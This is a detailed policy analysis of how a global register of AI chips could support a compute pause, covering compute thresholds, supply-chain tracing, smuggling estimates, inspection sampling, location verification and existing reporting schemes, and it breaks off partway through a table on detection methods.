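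Leaving out home computers also adds little risk for now. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could assemble that many in secret.

However, Plan A might eventually restrict consumer hardware too. If production were on track to reach about twice its current level, the plan suggests a cap-and-trade system for consumer chips, a redesign that prevents them from training AI, or both. On current trends this would happen in the mid-2030s. The reader with the old server parts objects most to chips that restrict what their owner can do, so this fallback mostly confirms that reader's fear.

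Who can move the line also matters. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* warns of function creep, as when a government introduces facial recognition to find missing children and then uses it for mass surveillance. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the cluster limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. This safeguard would mostly protect those two governments, and a hobbyist elsewhere would have no say.

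The objection is therefore much weaker against a two-year pause with a high line than against a regime meant to last for decades.

### What happens to the line as chips and algorithms improve

A line set at a fixed amount of compute would cover cheaper machines each year as chip prices fall. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls 30 percent a year. At that rate, the 16 H100e that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost $84,000 in 2030 and $14,000 in 2035. A line at 16 H100e would first reach small businesses, then keen hobbyists, and after about 15 years a $2,500 gaming PC. A line at 1,000 H100e would take 26 years to reach a PC at that price.

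The buildings needed to reach a fixed compute threshold also get smaller. A cluster at the 2023 order's threshold needed about 60 MW of IT power when built with H100s, but would need only about 45 MW at the compute per megawatt of today's largest sites. A power limit has the opposite problem, because the amount of compute that fits under 20 MW keeps growing.

Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the line over time, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, the smallest cluster that inspectors monitor would have to shrink at the same rate. A threshold that started at 16 H100e would fall below a single H100 within three years and reach the level of today's common gaming PC in less than five. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone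 could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try, which is one reason their draft also bans research on better algorithms.

Buterin's pause has no such ban but is much shorter. If the line were set at 1,000 H100e, two years of algorithmic progress would let about 110 H100e do the same work, which is still far more than any home machine has. But the register has to exist before the pause, perhaps for many years, and algorithms would improve during that time too.

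His remark that a laptop will probably do in five years what a supercomputer does today is wrong about raw speed. The RTX 5070, a desktop graphics card, performs 30.87 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, a little less than the 35.86 trillion of NEC's Earth Simulator, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2002 to 2004, according to Hackaday. So even a desktop card took more than twenty years to come close. The comparison also favors the card, because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, which take more work to process.

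He comes closer if better algorithms count. Suppose a laptop starts at 0.1 H100e, which is generous. Over five years, a 30 percent annual fall in prices would make a laptop at the same price about 6 times as fast, and threefold annual gains in algorithms would multiply its effective compute by 243. It could then train roughly what 145 H100e can train today. That is half the university cluster in the table and about a ten-thousandth of Colossus 2. On the same assumptions, the laptop would need about 11 years to match Colossus 2. It would probably take longer, because consumer hardware has been improving more slowly than data-center chips.

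Lawmakers could let the line move automatically. In a letter about chip exports, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a rolling threshold, along with a trigger to keep China's total compute at no more than 10 percent of America's. The target of a compute pause is also a percentage, so its line could rise with the world's stock of compute, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the Costs of AI Chip Production*. At that rate, a line of 1,000 H100e would rise to almost 11,000 in two years.

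But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If algorithms also improve, a cluster just under the rising line could train a model that would take nearly 100,000 H100e today. It would be safer to keep the line near 1,000 H100e, review it every year, and bar regulators from lowering it below, say, 100 times the computing power of the fastest home computer on sale.

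## Can AI chips be traced from the factory to the rack?

Outsiders can't name the owner of about 9.4 million H100e, but the companies that made and sold those chips kept records of them. These records trace most AI chips to their first buyer, but don't reliably show where the chips are after that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025.

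A register could follow new chips much more closely if it started at the factory. Chips that owners already have would still need a separate count.

### From wafer to rack

An AI chip starts as a pattern on a silicon wafer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the wafers for nearly all the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design, and SMIC makes them for Chinese designers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for AI chips. A plant's owner knows how many wafers it processed for each customer and how many of the dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) failed their tests, but outsiders have to guess both numbers.

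Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large volumes. An H100 has 80 GB of it, and the later H200 has 141 GB. Memory sales therefore limit the number of chips that anyone could have built, and a registrar could compare that limit with the wafer records.

TSMC joins most of the dies to their memory in a step called advanced packaging. Chips are easy to miscount here because each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains two dies. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, so the number of chips was 3 million.

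More companies are involved once the chips go into servers. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia earned about a fifth of its data-center revenue from selling complete H100 servers. Much of the rest came from chips that Dell, Supermicro and others assembled into servers. The assemblers know which chips went into which server and who ordered it, but a registrar would have to collect that information from all of them. Newer Nvidia chips mostly come in racks of 72 that cost around $3 million each, and a rack is easier to track than 72 loose chips.

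Sales are also concentrated in a few companies. According to Voronoi's breakdown, Nvidia and Google accounted for 87 percent of the compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The route for Google's chips has been the simplest, because Broadcom orders them from TSMC and delivers them to Google, which runs them itself. That route is becoming less simple now that outside customers such as Anthropic have started to buy the chips.

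Chips leave the manufacturer's accounts when they are delivered, but they may not be running yet. Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming that installation takes three months. At the sales rate of late 2026, the same delay would leave about 9 million H100e in warehouses, on trucks or in unfinished buildings.

The records get much worse at resale. A manufacturer has no general duty to find out what its customer did with the chips, and a broker has good reasons not to disclose it. Nvidia does visit some customers. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to require an inspection, but Nvidia's staff wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed.

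### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with plutonium, which they can't follow gram by gram through a plant. They use material balance accounting instead. At regular intervals they work out how much there should be and compare it with how much they can find:

*unexplained remainder = opening stock + production − known holdings − scrap*

The remainder is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors have to judge whether the remainder is larger than those errors can explain. This works badly for large flows. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, measurement error could hide the loss of 80 kg, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb.

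Chips should be easier to trace because an inspector with access can count them exactly, but estimates made without access have large errors. The table shows a balance for the first nine months of 2026.

| Item | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, end of 2025 | 20.2 |
| Plus production, January to September 2026 | 22.0 |
| Minus scrap | 0.3 |
| Minus holdings of named owners | 32.8 |
| Unexplained remainder | 9.1 |

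The opening stock and production figures are the ones behind the earlier estimate of 42 million H100e. The scrap figure counts every chip sold in 2022 as thrown away. Adding every chip sold in 2023 would bring it to only 1.6 million H100e by Epoch AI's quarterly figures, so scrap can't explain much of the remainder. The holdings figure is based on the assumption that named owners still have 78 percent of the stock, as they did at the end of 2025.

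If total sales and known holdings are each within 10 percent of the truth and their errors are independent, the difference between them could be off by about 5.3 million H100e in either direction, which puts it between roughly 4 and 14 million. A 90 percent cut can leave only 4.2 million H100e running, which is less than the possible error.

Ten percent may be optimistic. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon published a figure. The cut removed roughly 740,000 H100e, more than the central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's model also estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, while Huang gave a figure of 3 million. That shortfall equals over a million H100e, although the model's estimate for the previous generation was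 somewhat too high.

The total also leaves out custom chips from Meta, Microsoft and several smaller designers. Epoch AI thinks these chips are probably less than 10 percent of the world's compute, which could still be up to about 4 million H100e.

The balance has a more basic problem, which is that Epoch AI works out most of the known holdings from Nvidia's revenue, which it also uses to estimate sales. If the sales figure is wrong, the holdings are probably wrong in the same direction, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by measuring the closing stock themselves. A registrar would need the owners' inventories, and inspectors to check a sample of them.

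Better records can make a balance informative, at least for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so are about 37 percent of the imports, far too many to be a counting error. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a data center, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling.

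A registrar also has to count sales and inventories as of the same date. Shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. If the registrar compared sales up to September with inventories from June, about 9 million H100e from all manufacturers would seem to be missing.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which has created a black market. Epoch AI estimated its size in two ways, one based on chips diverted from the legal supply chain outside China and the other on chips resold inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

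Epoch AI collected twelve cases of chip diversion from indictments and press investigations. The smallest involves a college student and six older chips. Together, the cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90 percent of that compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The other is Megaspeed's missing chips, which amount to 111,000 H100e.

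Many of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly claim only that servers worth $510 million arrived there, although other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the total did. They also allege that the buyer could not store or use most of what it ordered. A registrar would have noticed the mismatch by comparing the buyer's purchases with its data centers.

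Epoch AI handles these doubts with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain number from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a distribution. Its diversion model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the Supermicro servers that reached China, and zero to 50,000 for Megaspeed's diverted chips. Epoch AI then applies a discount, assuming that reports are about 80 percent accurate, and divides by the share of smuggling that is detected. The median for that share is 25 percent, a figure that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

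A rough calculation by hand uses the middle of each range. Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and the other ten cases 30,000, for a total of 191,000. The accuracy discount reduces this to 153,000, and dividing by 25 percent gives about 610,000. The full simulation has a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate affects the diversion estimate far more than any other input. Epoch AI gives it a range of 10 to 80 percent (10 to 60 in a footnote). In the hand calculation, rates of 10 and 80 percent give 1.5 million and 190,000 H100e, which spans nearly the full interval. The estimate is therefore largely a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

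The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 distributors in 2024, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others taking orders for thousands. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year and 20 to 200 in 2025, when there was less reporting on how many there were. It assumes each one sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months in 2025 when the United States blocked H20 sales. One large seller reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware in those months.

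Sales by different vendors tend to rise and fall together in the model, because treating them as independent would make the total look too certain. About 82 percent of chips are assumed to pass through such vendors, and the model then adds the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI blends the two, with more weight on diversion, and arrives at a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. Smuggling seems to have grown quickly, from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The estimate leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, most of which is legal.

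The combined interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, so errors in one partly cancel errors in the other. But five of the twelve diversion cases also appear on the resale side, and both models depend on what reporters found. If reporters miss most smuggling, both estimates will be too low.

Agreement with earlier estimates also adds little support, because the estimates share a source. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and reached a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch AI's resale model also borrows from the think tank.

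Customs records are more independent. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers at the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, it would be about 180,000 H100e. The difference may include other servers, and the two countries may classify goods differently, but a gap this large on one route makes the bottom of the study's range look low.

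Manufacturers had counted the smuggled chips as sales, so smuggling mainly affects what outsiders know about where chips are. Sales records would have given roughly the right world total but placed hundreds of thousands of H100e in the wrong country. At the end of 2025, a 90 percent cut in running compute could have left 2 million H100e running, three times the median estimate for smuggled chips, while a 99 percent cut could have left only 200,000, fewer than the estimated number smuggled.

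A global register would have less trouble with these chips than export controls do, because it would only have to get their Chinese owners to list them, not keep the chips out of China. Selling them inside China is also legal. But a coming pause would give owners everywhere a reason to hide their chips, including owners who have no reason to now.

### China's own production

Outside records are weakest for chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI has to rely on other analysts' estimates of Huawei's output, which disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis put that output at about 805,000 Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein put it at 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had until recently been using imported memory and dies from TSMC.

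Epoch AI estimates 800,000 chips, equal to 530,000 H100e (interval 450,000 to 620,000). That interval seems too narrow, since one published estimate is a quarter of the central one. Epoch AI itself warns in its data notes against taking the ranges for Huawei's chip numbers too literally. The speed of the chips is also uncertain, because published figures for one common Ascend model range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second.

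Ordinary company accounts would help a lot. Cambricon, a smaller chip designer listed in Shanghai, reported that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI estimated from revenue and price that about 7,200 of those sold were cheap chips for small devices, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. These amount to only about 29,000 H100e, but the count is much more reliable than any available for Huawei, which sold roughly 18 times as much compute. Cambricon will soon matter more, because it has reportedly set a target of 500,000 chips for 2026.

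An error of 400,000 H100e in Huawei's output would be about 1 percent of the world's current stock, but it would matter far more for checking what China declares. Chinese owners had about 1.12 million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding the study's interval for smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.4 and 2.7 million. Even if outsiders had known Huawei's output exactly, they would have had little basis for rejecting any Chinese declaration in that range.

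SMIC's production records and records of the memory that goes into Chinese chips would settle much of this, but foreign inspectors could see them only with China's consent. A pause needs China's agreement anyway, and that agreement could include access to SMIC's records.

### Should inspectors track chips or buildings?

Scher and Thiergart argue for concentrating on chips, mainly because of distributed training, in which several distant sites train one model. If developers can do this well, clusters of 5,000 chips become important. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. A cluster with the same performance also becomes harder to detect over time, because chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year.

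Searching for buildings would also turn up many irrelevant ones. In 2024, work other than AI used more than 80 percent of the electricity in data centers. Some of the irrelevant sites run classified government networks, and governments would resist inspections there. An inspector who did get in would end up counting AI chips anyway. Because so few plants make the chips, it is simpler to count them as they leave the factory and require each later owner to account for them.

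Buildings are still useful as a check. A company that declares 10,000 chips but has cooling for 100,000 would need to explain the difference. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but think that monitoring data centers alone may be enough for domestic rules, where inspectors don't have to contend with a foreign government.

Chips can't be tracked retroactively. For a chip that left the factory in 2024, the records show the first buyer and perhaps an address. Scher and Thiergart would therefore start with a census, in which owners declare their chips and inspectors visit to confirm the declarations, and then monitor the declared chips to make sure they stay where they are. This should work fairly well for the hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI compute, but it would be much harder for chips that brokers have already resold.

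The old chips matter less as new ones make up more of the stock. On current trends, the world would have about 53 million H100e in January 2027. If factory tracking began then and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the older chips would make up 39 percent of the stock after one year and 16 percent after two, and would drop below 10 percent only during the third year. Until then, a 90 percent cut would require finding some of the older chips, even if tracking from the factory were perfect.

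### Leaks from new production

The same growth makes small leaks from the factory serious. If the stock triples in a year, the year's output is twice the opening stock, so a 5 percent leak from new production equals 10 percent of the opening stock, or 3.3 percent of the stock at the end of the year. In general, if the stock grows by a factor *g* and a share *l* of new production goes unregistered, the leak as a share of the opening stock is *l*(*g* − 1).

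This is close to what happened in 2025. Going by Epoch AI's sales figures for earlier years, the stock grew from about 6.8 million H100e to 20.2 million, so the year's output was 13.4 million. Smugglers are thought to have taken 480,000 H100e to China that year, which would be 3.6 percent of output and 7 percent of the opening stock. These shares suggest that 5 percent is a realistic figure to plan for, though they aren't a direct forecast for a register, because export controls aim at particular destinations.

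The problem would be worse if factories kept working during a pause. At the current growth rate, the world would add about 66 million H100e in the year after September 2026, on top of the 42 million it had then. If 5 percent of the new chips leaked, 3.3 million H100e would be outside the register. Even if every existing chip had stopped, those would use up most of the 4.2 million H100e that a 90 percent cut would leave running. For a 99 percent cut, the leak would have to stay below about 0.6 percent.

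Governments could avoid this by halting AI chip production during the pause. They would still have to account for the roughly 9 million H100e that had left the factory but weren't yet running, more than twice what a 90 percent cut allows.

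## What would a register record, and what exists already?

No government appears to keep a list of AI chips that is good enough to support a compute pause. The closest schemes at the end of 2026 record either chips that cross a border or the electricity that data centers use. A register could take most of its methods from arms control and ordinary stocktaking, and the largest sites could be added within days. Keeping it up to date would be harder, because the world's stock of AI compute more than triples each year.

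### From first declaration to scrap

Owners would first declare what they have. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives each government 120 days to submit a list of all clusters above 16 H100e. The list must include the location, type and quantity of the chips, the links between them, and their serial numbers where possible. For a pause, the register would also need the name of the company that runs the hardware, since that company would have to turn it off.

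Even honest owners would need clear instructions on what to count, such as whether a Blackwell GPU with two dies counts as one chip or two.

Serial numbers for each chip let officials notice when two owners declare the same chip or when nobody declares it. For racks that arrive fully assembled, the manufacturer could supply one number for the rack and a list of the chips inside. A cryptographic key inside each chip would identify it more reliably than a printed number, because an inspector could test whether the chip holds the right key.

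Officials would then compare the declarations with manufacturers' and distributors' sales lists. Suppose the lists show 10,000 serial numbers going to a cloud company, and the company declares 9,200. It would have to explain the other 800, for example by naming a buyer, who should have declared those serial numbers. This check is much more precise than subtracting one uncertain total from another, but it works only as far back as the sellers recorded serial numbers.

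After that, the register has to be kept up to date as chips move or break. Under the MIRI draft, governments would give at least 14 days' notice of any transfer, a central technical body would have to approve it, and inspectors could watch. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. Otherwise, anyone could explain a missing chip by saying it had been thrown away.

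Governments would also send a new list at least every 90 days. At the current growth rate, the world's stock of compute increases by about 34 percent in that time. If new chips went on the register only at these updates, coverage would fall below 90 percent after about a month, and a quarter of the stock would be missing just before the next update. The reports of deliveries and transfers would therefore matter more than the quarterly lists.

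### How many racks would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small random sample. If a site has *N* racks, of which *m* are misdeclared, and inspectors check *n* of them, then:

*chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − m, n) ÷ C(N, n)*

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. When the sample is a small part of the total, the chance is close to 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*n*. The table gives the results for a site with 1,000 racks.

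| Misdeclared racks | Chance of finding one if inspectors check 100 | If they check 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

The number of racks inspectors need to check depends mostly on the share that are misdeclared and hardly at all on the size of the register. If 1 percent are misdeclared, checking about 300 racks gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, whether the register lists 10,000 racks or 200,000. If 10 percent are misdeclared, 29 checks are enough.

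Megaspeed's missing chips, about 37 percent of its imports, would have been easy to detect. If it had declared every chip as present at its sites, inspectors checking ten at random would have had a 99 percent chance of picking at least one that wasn't there.

A single worldwide sample wouldn't satisfy rival governments, though. If China has 5 percent of the world's racks, only about 15 of 300 random checks would take place there. If 1 percent of China's racks were misdeclared, those 15 checks would have only a 14 percent chance of finding at least one. The United States would therefore want about 300 checks in China, and China would want as many in the United States, which still seems manageable.

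The visits have to be unannounced. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes an American bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, which owners can prepare for if they know the date. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors already rely on short-notice visits.

A more serious limit is that a sample drawn from the register can't include chips that nobody declared. Sales records and tips from employees are more useful for finding those. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report export violations (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Similar rewards could be offered for reporting undeclared chips.

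Penalties have to be large enough to offset the low chance of getting caught. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding an undeclared rack worth $3 million. If the only penalty is losing the rack, the owner's expected loss is $300,000, probably far less than the rack could earn while most other chips were off. The penalty would have to be $30 million to raise the expected loss to the full price of the rack.

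Fines won't deter a government that hides its own chips. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions instead. The other side could also punish the violation by turning its own chips back on, but that would end the pause.

### Checking location by signal delay

A chip could also help to confirm where it is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

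*maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × response time ÷ 2*

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks and indirect cables also delay replies, so a late reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away.

The method therefore works well for ruling out distant countries but not for identifying a building. A reply within 2 milliseconds doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, since Malaysia's Nusajaya site is just across the strait. More landmarks would narrow the area, but a registrar would still need an address from the owner and an inspector to confirm it.

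The timing also locates only whatever holds the chip's private key, the secret number used to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. One advantage over inspections, they note, is that owners could reveal a chip's general location without letting foreigners into the building.

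Signal timing can locate chips that are already installed. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system now estimates location from signal delay and server data. It covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). If each GPU provides as much compute as 1 to 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them would be 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

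The chip industry has disagreed in public about whether this can work on a large scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, but on November 30 it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers, which suggests that the system works.

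The system may not hold up against a government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready in months. Adding the mechanisms to existing chips might then take another one to two years, and owners could refuse to install the software. A pause before about 2030 would probably have to rely on inspectors to count chips and cameras to show that the chips stay put. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start using both immediately. Signal timing would mostly help inspectors decide where to go first.

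### How MIRI's draft would gather the chips

The MIRI draft goes further than a list. It would move most AI chips into declared sites where inspectors could monitor them, starting with the largest clusters:

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100e |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100e |
| Year 2 | Above 16 H100e |

On the first day, owners would have to report their clusters, and domestic and foreign inspectors would go to the major data centers to make sure no one removed any chips. By day 10, officials would use sales records and interviews with builders and technicians to find the medium-sized sites. The search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e would take most of the two years.

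Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners, if inspectors could secure them. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move into monitored sites, where their owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved early. The US government could take chips for public use if it paid fair compensation. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an international airport.

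The first deadlines are easier to meet than they seem, because Scher and colleagues assume that governments will be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement starts. They think intelligence agencies probably know where the large data centers are, and that officials could locate them in days or weeks even without earlier tracking. Moving the hardware to monitored sites could take longer, since some of those sites might need more space and power.

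The draft's legal text requires governments to locate and consolidate everything above 16 H100e within 120 days, but its timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters. The longer period is more believable. Scher and colleagues admit that working in stages might give governments more time to hide chips.

A pause with a threshold of 1,000 H100e would need only the first two stages. Smaller clusters could stay off the register, and larger ones could sit idle where they are, so hardly any chips would have to move. Scher and colleagues expect these stages to cover most of the world's chips, based on a curve fitted to Pilz and colleagues' dataset. That dataset left out most of the world's compute and probably missed small clusters more often than large ones, so the curve may overstate how much these stages would cover.

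### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Arms-control treaties often begin with declarations. Under START I, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons. Each side could check the other's list against satellite images and send inspectors, who made hundreds of visits in the first few years. A chip register could also combine declarations with satellite images and inspections.

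An AI compute register could have to cover far more than nuclear agreements do, however. START I allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers, while there are tens of millions of AI chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, but a register could need thousands of entries just for the clusters whose owners outsiders can't identify.

Missiles also belong to governments, whereas chips change hands and earn money every hour, and their locations may be commercial secrets. Satellites can see a missile silo, which takes years to build, but they can see only the building around a chip. New chips arrive so quickly that a list as old as the ones superpowers used to exchange would be useless.

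Nuclear inspectors have to worry about very small errors, because a few hidden warheads could destroy several cities. Chips are easier in this respect, since a few hundred missing ones would make almost no difference to a 90 percent cut.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Several governments and companies already collect some of the information that a register would need.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | What it counts |
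|---|---|---|
| EU data center reporting | In force | Power and energy use |
| US energy surveys | In force | Energy use |
| US export licenses | In force | Chips approved for export |
| Chip Security Act | Not yet law | Location of exported chips |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Compulsory for some customers | Chips |
| Chinese official statistics | Published | Total compute |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Neither chips nor power |
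| US-China dialogue | Announced | Neither chips nor power |

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy and water use every year. At the density of today's largest sites, 500 kW supports about 550 H100e, so the directive's threshold would cover almost any site needed for a register that starts at 1,000 H100e. But the reports don't show which sites have AI chips, sites used only for defense are exempt, and Europe has only about 5 percent of the world's compute. American energy surveys are less useful because the main federal survey of commercial buildings covers only a sample of them, which is enough to estimate a national total but not to list addresses.

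The Chip Security Act would come closer to counting chips. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips abroad and tell the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill. Congress had not agreed on a final text by early December.

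Chipmakers might be able to comply without signal timing. An early version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepts on-site audits or certificates from American companies that control the chips. In the version that the committee approved, the Commerce Department has a year to decide which method to require. The bill's larger weakness for a pause is that it leaves out chips that stay in the United States, which has more than three quarters of the world's AI compute by one count. A later amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) applies the duty before export or before a transfer within a foreign country.

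Nvidia's own requirement has a similar gap. It applies only to "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so the largest American owners are exempt. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips after delivery but hasn't said what happens to customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

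New US export rules have produced more records since November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100e) of remote computing to Chinese-owned companies. Linked data centers count as one, and exporters have to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers. Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries also need licenses. The new rules formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, whose worldwide license requirement could have produced records of far more exports.

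But an export license doesn't show that chips were delivered. The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, and in August it put its revenue from Chinese data centers near zero. A register based on the approvals could have included hundreds of thousands of chips that never arrived.

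China publishes a national total for its computing capacity, so its government presumably collects figures from computing centers. There is no public sign that it keeps a list of individual chips, or that it would share one.

Neither the White House accord that six American technology companies signed in September 2026 nor the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced the same month appears to include an inventory of hardware. The accord deals with internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The dialogue could be a place to start, since the two countries have almost 90 percent of the world's AI compute. In an early stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, the two governments would confidentially tell each other once a year where their data centers are and how much capacity they have.

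## Could a large stock of chips stay hidden?

A site with 100,000 H100e would be very hard to hide, and outsiders would probably find one with 10,000 unless a government was concealing it. At 1,000 H100e a data center looks much like other commercial buildings, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container. Anyone with a large hidden stock would therefore have to spread it over many sites. The hidden total might reach one or two million H100e. That would still allow a 90 percent cut, with little room for other failures, but it would make a 99 percent cut impossible.

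### What each method can find

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* starts from the principle that any hardware that could be used to break an agreement must be under someone's control. Authorities must therefore stop people from acquiring chips outside the system, find chips already outside it, and keep registered chips from leaving. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for a breaking point, the cluster size below which the available methods stop working.

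They conclude that as clusters get smaller, searching for hidden sites stops working before monitoring chip production or inspecting registered chips does. New chips come from a few factories whatever the size of the cluster they end up in, and inspectors can check registered chips one by one. But inspectors searching for hidden sites don't know whether there is anything to find, and smaller sites leave fewer traces.

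The table gives their ratings for a site that nobody is trying to hide.

| Method | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Nobody's permission |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Access to the airspace |
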